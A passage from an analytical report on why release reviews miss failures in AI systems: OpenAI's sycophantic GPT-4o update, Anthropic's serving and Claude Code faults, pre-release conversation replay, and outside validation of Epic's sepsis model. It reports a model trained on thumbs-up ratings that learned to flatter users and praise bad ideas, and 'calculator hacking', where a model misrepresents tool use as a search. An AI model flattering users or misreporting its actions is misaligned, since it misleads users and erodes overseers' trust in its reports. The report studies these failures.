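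The only warning came from the spot checks. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The offline evaluations looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the update, so the company launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a much clearer warning about the leading candidate, which staff called HH. In the A/B test, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too heavily. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

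OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's account. If the newspaper's sources are right, the review found the failure, and the people who decided to launch overruled the review.

The A/B test was also a poor way to settle the disagreement. It counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model on, so a model that had learned to collect them would do well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy praise for a bad plan but regret the plan a month later, after the A/B test has ended.

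The decision had some justification, though. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all of them good. Models often feel slightly odd, so a company that cancelled a launch whenever somebody felt uneasy would release few of them. Testers can also easily convince themselves that a problem exists or that it doesn't.

OpenAI could instead have treated the unease as a reason to write a quick test. For example, staff could have given both versions the same 200 bad business plans and counted how many each one praised. Two hundred plans would have been enough to reliably detect a rise from, say, 20% praised to 35%.

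### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. Users complained almost immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

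Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version, known as GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The company did not want to go back further than GG because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. A review that compares each new version only with the last one can let a model get slightly worse many times in a row.

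OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
- let some users volunteer to try versions early
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations

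OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, included the sycophancy test. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so its better score on a similar test is unsurprising. Early A/B tests are more convincing because they measured responses in real conversations. In those tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

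OpenAI later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new releases. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the previous month's version, both offline and in the A/B test, though the A/B result was statistically weak. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it was investigating. That may have been reasonable, since the model still did better than the August version, but it means that a poor result on a new test won't necessarily stop a release.

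The addendum also explains why A/B tests are bad at measuring rare harms. Very few conversations involve a mental health crisis, and an A/B test covers only a small share of users, so the estimates have "wide error bars".

### Anthropic's three server faults

Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 came from the software that serves its models, while the models stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and aims for equally good answers from all of them.

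The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read much longer texts, and from 5 August about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for that version. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

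The routing was also "sticky", so if a person's first message went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. Some people therefore had a bad experience for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers. This caused the models to occasionally produce words or characters that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai greeting, for example, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

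The third fault had been there for months. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on one type of chip the most probable token sometimes disappeared before the model could pick it. Parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and ranked different tokens as most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

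In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a proper fix for the precision problem and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip. This fault made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for some combinations of settings.

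An engineer who reviewed the August change would have seen a real problem with a sound fix. To object, they would have had to know that the old workaround had an effect nobody had intended. The compiler fault was also very hard to reproduce, because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then releases them to a small group first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not lead to a wrong final answer. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company also says it relied too heavily on "noisy" evaluations,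 whose scores vary by chance.

### How many tests it takes to see a small fault

Some arithmetic shows how badly noise can hide a fault like the misrouting. Anthropic has not said how much worse the misrouted answers were, so the pass rates here are invented. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks, but at only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average success rate is:

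0.992 × 80% + 0.008 × 40% = 79.68%

The average falls by only 0.32 percentage points, even though the fault halves the success rate for the people it hits.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of trials needed to detect such a fall. When each version answers its own random set of questions, the number of trials per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v*₁ + *v*₂) ÷ *d*²

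Here *d* is the difference to detect, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ measure how much the results of each version vary. For a pass-or-fail test with an 80% success rate, *v* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the small fall barely changes it. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, counting apparent changes in either direction. The number 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size *d*. So:

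*n* = 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0032² ≈ 245,000

The test would need about 245,000 trials of each version. Ordinary evaluations are far smaller. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation. With 1,000 trials of each version, the smallest fall this test could reliably detect is about 5 points. According to *evalci* (2026), a statistics library for comparing models, a gap of 2 points between two models is often noise, even with a few thousand questions.

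Giving both versions the same questions helps because some questions are hard for any model, and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison. In one of Miller's examples, this removes a third of the variance, which would reduce 245,000 to about 164,000. Two versions of the same model should agree more closely than the models in that example, so the reduction could be larger.

A better approach is to test each type of server separately instead of averaging over all of them. If Anthropic had done this, the fall from 80% to 40% on the wrongly configured servers would have shown up in about 20 trials of each kind. Anthropic could have run this check without suspecting the routing, by sending the same short test to every type of server, with the kind of requests each one was actually receiving.

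In the worst hour, the average would have fallen by 6.4 points, and about 680 trials per version would have been enough to detect the drop. But evaluations can only detect a routing fault if their requests go through the same routing as everyone else's. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which should catch a fault as large as the one on 31 August. These evaluations could still easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, unless somebody splits the results by server. The company has also developed more sensitive evaluations and a test for unexpected characters.

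### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Users disagreed about whether the extra speed was worth the lower intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but the company misjudged how much people would mind.

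The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work but no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug probably also used up people's usage limits faster.

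This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code every day. It only affected sessions that had been idle for an hour, which short automated tests would not normally imitate. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. So the staff were testing a slightly different product from the one customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

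Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code to show them. A useful reviewer must also raise few enough false alarms that engineers keep reading its comments.

The third change was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. It set a limit of 25 words between actions and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

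Someone who runs 20 evaluations at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm, so a drop on a single evaluation is weak evidence by itself. A similar drop in two models is less likely to be due to chance. If the figure means three percentage points, an ordinary test could also have detected it. Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions, 969 questions are enough to detect a difference of that size. The earlier tests probably missed the problem because they measured the wrong tasks.

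Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to this prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will reach users gradually, after a longer trial period. More Anthropic staff will also use the exact version that customers have.

### Three reasons a review misses a failure

OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might become sycophantic, and its Model Spec included sycophancy, but the release review had no test for it. A company's list of risks can cover much more than its tests do. This is the easiest kind of gap to close, because someone can go through the list and check which test covers each risk.

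The compiler fault and the caching bug came from interactions that nobody foresaw. For the compiler fault, neither the fix for the precision problem nor the removal of the workaround looked dangerous. The caching bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's reasoning. A team checking these parts one at a time, as in an FMEA, might well have found nothing wrong with any of them. Testing the whole system in the form customers use helps, but a tester still has to trigger the fault, for example by leaving a session idle for an hour.

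The evaluations were meant to detect reduced quality, but they were too weak to detect the misrouting, which affected 0.8% of requests. Adding new kinds of question would not have solved this. The company needed either far more trials or separate results for each type of server.

Most of the failures had more than one of these causes. The flattery involved an interaction as well as a missing test, and the prompt line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The lower default effort doesn't fit any of the three causes, because Anthropic measured the drawback and accepted it.

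### Users as the last test

User complaints prompted both of Anthropic's investigations and helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its update. How quickly this worked varied a lot.

| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April | 4 days |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 8 days |
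| Compiler fault | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | 10 to 18 days |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Prompt line | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, and anyone could post a screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible idea. By contrast, a programmer who got a poor answer from Claude couldn't tell whether the cause was a fault, a hard task or a badly worded request. Anthropic says in both of its post-mortems that it also found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

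Complaints are also an unreliable guide to the size of a problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the head of the security company TrustedSec said his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another security company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Nolan presents both findings as signs of a decline, but Veracode's one-point difference could easily be chance, and it compares two models instead of the same tool before and after the changes.

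Users were right that something had changed, however, and some felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. According to Nolan, the company's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly reduced quality to save it. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, but the suspicion was understandable, because the company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure and a lower default effort uses less computing power.

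People who like a harmful behaviour are unlikely to report it. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe, for example, is more likely to thank it than to press the thumbs-down button. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people describing extraordinary conversations of this kind. The emails were useful warnings, although their senders did not mean them as complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, not all of them connected to the April update. Three of those people died.

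Post-mortems are a biased sample because companies write them about failures that somebody noticed, usually in public. They don't show how many bad updates release reviews stopped, or how many small faults remain in deployed systems, so we can't use them to estimate what share of failures those reviews catch.

### Finding the cause

Users could see that Claude was forgetting things, but they couldn't discover that a setting meant to apply once was applying at every turn. Anthropic's engineers could, because they had the code and a record of every change. They also reduced the compiler fault to a short program that reproduced it and sent it to the engineers responsible for the compiler. Only OpenAI's staff could compare the reward signals behind different versions of GPT-4o.

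OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins in its answers asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their investigation of the complaints. Mentions of it in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

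Staff then checked which conversations mentioned goblins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, making them nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Staff also compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

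The habit of mentioning goblins had also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit. An outsider could have measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but could not have traced the habit to a reward signal.

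### Replaying old conversations before a release

OpenAI has since developed a check that depends less on someone thinking of the right test. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that staff take recent conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, delete the old model's last response and have the new model write another. Automated graders then look for known and new kinds of unwanted behaviour.

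Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested deployment simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. It can be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from past conversations, only on disallowed content such as sexual material. In those categories the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the existing tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

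The method did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer than the baseline's in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. The simulation is most useful when behaviour changes a lot between models, which is also when a release review matters most.

Williams and colleagues say that replaying real conversations turns coverage into two smaller problems, simulating enough conversations and noticing what is wrong with them. The first limits what the method can detect, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The second caused trouble with GPT-4o. A replay in April 2025 would have produced plenty of flattering answers, but a grader would still have had to recognise flattery as a fault.

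The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For a similar reason, a replay would have missed Anthropic's misrouted requests unless the replayed conversations had gone through the same faulty routing.

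## Testing by outsiders: the Epic Sepsis Model

OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own products and could look at any of their records. Outside testers usually see much less, but they can decide for themselves what a product ought to achieve. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals were already using, against their own standard and found that it did much worse than its seller had reported.

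The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses, drugs and procedures. Several times an hour it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. By 2021 it had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

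### What the seller reported

Epic told customers that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Since a hospital stay produces many scores, testers usually compare each patient's highest one.

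The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration measures whether its probabilities are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 100 of them should develop it. If software halved every prediction, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong, and a hospital that kept its old alert threshold would get far fewer alerts.

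### The Michigan test

The University of Michigan's hospital had licensed the Epic Sepsis Model. Karandeep Singh, a researcher there, chaired a new committee on the hospital's use of machine learning and became curious about products whose makers disclosed little. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that nobody had independently checked the model.

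Singh's team took the scores of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis much as the US government's health agencies do, and counted only scores from before it began. The AUROC was 0.63, and the calibration was poor as well. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
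| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations, so a patient with an alert was slightly less than twice as likely to have it as the average patient. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and caught 843 cases. Choosing the same number at random would have caught about 460.

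Doctors were already treating most of those 843 patients in time. Only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway. That left nearly 700 patients, those who most needed a warning, with neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

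### A model that watched the doctors

Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, when they recognised it. But, he adds, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". If nobody noticed or billed for a patient's sepsis, the training data counted the patient as not having it.

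Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics, which raises the score and triggers an alert for the condition the doctor already suspects. Rismani and colleagues listed nearly the same hazard for the Dutch hospital's model for preterm infants, before anyone there was relying on that model.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the Epic model's performance depended on doctors' actions. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they included in the evaluation.

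| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital can therefore look excellent or useless. In the first row, alerts about patients who already had sepsis count as successes. The second row still includes many late alerts, because in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Only the third row measures whether the alerts give doctors new information, and there the model did no better than chance.

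Some of the decline occurred because predicting early is harder. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so more than half of that fall may come from the harder task and the rest from losing the information in doctors' orders. Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the Epic model's measured performance. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis usually met the criteria within a few hours of arriving, so the first group had many more opportunities to receive a high score by chance.

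Late and false alerts also cause alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore alarms. Staff who responded every time a score passed the threshold would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours.

### Why Epic's own tests looked better

Singh and Epic disagreed about what sepsis was and when it started, not about Epic's calculations, and Epic's definition happened to hide the model's weaknesses. If the same billing codes label both the training data and the test data, then when everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis, the model is scored as correct for missing it too. If sepsis is defined as starting when the doctor acts, a test cannot easily show that the doctor acted before the model's alert. The AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold, so it would be the same whether the hospital received ten alerts a day or a thousand.

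An earlier study shows how easily the problem could be missed. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), one of whom worked for Epic, tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*. Using billing codes to identify sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.73 and reported that 44% of alerts were right, nearly four times the Michigan figure. Much of that difference arose because sepsis was more common in this study, where it was coded in 18% of hospitalisations. If it had been as rare as in Michigan, about 20% of the same model's alerts would have been right.

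Bennett and colleagues also compared the model's timing with that of the hospitals' existing warning programme. The score reached the alert threshold a median of 7 hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. They reported this delay clearly but concluded that the model was moderately accurate and better than the old programme. Evidence that the alerts came late was therefore available two years before the Michigan study, in a paper co-written by an Epic employee.

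### Epic's reply

Epic said that Michigan's threshold was too low. It said the threshold would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", while a higher one would give ordinary doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula.

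The threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and Michigan Medicine used it for its own alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed more than 67% of the cases and could not have changed the AUROC. When a later study used a higher threshold and found the alerts slow, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that a lower one would have been more timely (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). Both replies are correct, and together they show that hospitals could adjust the threshold to get fewer false alarms or earlier alerts, but not both.

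Epic's better argument was based on patient outcomes. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic (2021) also publicised an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A system with a poor AUROC can still help patients, since an alert can make busy staff re-examine someone they already vaguely suspect has sepsis. The Michigan team measured the system's predictions, not its effect on deaths, so they could not determine whether it helped patients.

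Changes in death rates can also be hard to interpret. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) discusses a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. That study used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, so if the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among those patients would have fallen even if treatment did not improve.

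### Other hospitals, other results

A model might be a bad match for a single hospital, so researchers from Michigan and two other universities looked at more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, which put even the best hospital below Epic's range.

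*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits in 2023 to the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston. The model flagged 41% of the 5,433 patients with sepsis at some point during their stay, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper reports that the model caught 14.7% of cases within six hours of an alert. However, it gives both 550 and 1,126 as the number of patients who got an alert in those six hours, so the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 21%, which is poor even at the upper end.

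*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies, published from January 2018 to August 2025, in which outsiders tested seven of Epic's prediction tools. Only three of the studies tested the sepsis model, and its combined AUROC across them was 0.65.

Those three studies provide less independent evidence than it seems, because the two Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital. The third is the study of nine hospitals. The review also left out any study that did not report an AUROC, such as the one in Houston. Results varied so much between sites that the average is of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. Its performance elsewhere, including at Epic's three original health systems, is a weak guide to how it will perform at the buyer's own hospital.

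### The second version

Epic began work on a second version of the model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under Sepsis-3, an international definition based on failing organs and signs that staff suspect an infection. Each hospital can retrain the model on its own patients.

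Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), who include Singh and other critics of the first version, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors had acted, a test the first version had failed in Michigan, the second version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

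When the new model's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct. That threshold was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's setting. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the share caught there drops from 60% to about 42%.

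Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. A seller and a critic could therefore quote different AUROCs from this study, and both would be accurate.

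The unit of analysis affects the results as much as the definition does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without retraining it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, also in Massachusetts. Using each patient's highest score, they got an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

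Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes a model look better than it is, because the tester picks out the relevant scores knowing when sepsis began. If a patient has three false alarms on Monday and a correct one on Thursday, the tester counts only Thursday's, although a nurse on the ward would get all four. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to help staff, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones.

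When Wong and colleagues analysed individual predictions over a 12-hour window, they found a much smaller fall, to between 0.75 and 0.85. The four health systems in their study had retrained the model, and the researchers used a different calculation, so the Tufts result may be unusually bad. It is still a good reason for a hospital to count alerts as its own staff would receive them.

### Tests that a system passes

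Outside tests can also confirm a seller's claims. Patel and colleagues found seven studies of another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care. The combined AUROC was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80.

Duke University's Sepsis Watch has done well too. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system that had no part in building it. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the four sites, which is much more consistent than the first Epic model's results.

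The comparison is not quite fair to Epic. The researchers included members of Duke's own team, so not all the testers were outsiders, although the patients were new. The test also took place only in emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to pick out. When predicting sepsis within eight hours, Epic's second version reached 0.90 in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments but only 0.76 in intensive care. A test at Summa by people with no connection to Duke would be more convincing, though the existing result is better evidence than a developer's test on its own patients.

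### What outside testers need

The Michigan researchers were outsiders to Epic but worked for one of its customers, which gave them nearly everything they needed. They had every score and the time the model produced it, along with records of what happened to each patient and when staff ordered each drug and test. An academic who didn't work for a hospital would have had neither the scores nor the records, and even Epic's descriptions of its models are on a website for customers.

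They also needed their own outcome labels, because Epic's were part of the problem. The best method is for doctors to read each patient's notes, but that is impractical for 38,000 hospitalisations, so researchers write rules for a computer to apply. Dutta and colleagues checked theirs against 35 randomly chosen records. Such rules can still miss the same cases that Epic's labels missed. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their study, like Epic's first one, treats unrecognised sepsis as no sepsis.

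Hospitals can give testers access by running a model silently, without showing its alerts to clinicians, as the Dutch hospital did with its model for preterm infants. Mass General Brigham did this before deciding whether to use the second version. Silent running also keeps alerts from distorting the results, because live alerts can prompt clinicians to place orders that later count as evidence of sepsis. Silent running is harder when a hospital already depends on a model, so Wong and colleagues could not do it for both versions.

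Testers need permission to publish. If Michigan's contract with Epic had forbidden this, the hospital could still have changed its own alerts, but other customers would have had only what Michigan's researchers called "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". An editorial published with the Michigan study warned that hospitals may be unable to check more complex models themselves. It said developers should publish how a model performs and where they tested it, or give others the code and data on request.

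### What outside testers can't do

Outsiders tend to test a model late. Colorado's hospitals licensed the first version in 2017, and the Michigan results appeared in June 2021. A hospital can run its own silent test before switching a model on, but by then the product is on the market and other hospitals may be using it. A product can also stay in use after a bad result is published. Over 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues.

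Testers can also study only the hospitals they have access to. The three studies in the review cover about ten of the hundreds of hospitals that used the model, and most of those studied belong to large academic systems with staff who can run such tests. A small rural hospital is less likely to have such staff, and results from elsewhere may not apply to it.

Outside testers' findings depend on the outcomes they choose. In most studies of the Epic Sepsis Model, they checked whether the score rose before sepsis began. They did not check whether nurses trusted the alerts or whether more patients survived, and they did not look for ways someone could deliberately fool the model, which is a job for security-style auditors.

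A validation also measures performance only in the months it covers. The Michigan data ended in October 2019. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that nurses at the hospital complained of too many alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, and that the hospital paused the alerts.

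## Monitoring in use: four clinical systems, and what vendors sell

Monitoring means continuing to measure after a test like the Michigan one ends. A program collects data while the system runs, compares it with data from an earlier period, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a set amount.

### What a monitor can watch

Suppose a model estimates each hospital patient's risk of needing intensive care in the next 24 hours. A monitor can check some things as soon as the model runs, but can check others only later.

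| What the monitor watches | When it can | A problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Patients are much older than those in the training data |
| Missing and late data | At once | Blood results now reach the model four hours late |
| Outputs | At once | The share of patients rated high-risk has doubled |
| Staff responses | Within minutes or hours | Nurses dismiss nearly every alert |
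| Accuracy | When the true outcomes arrive | Of patients rated at 10% risk, 20% need intensive care |

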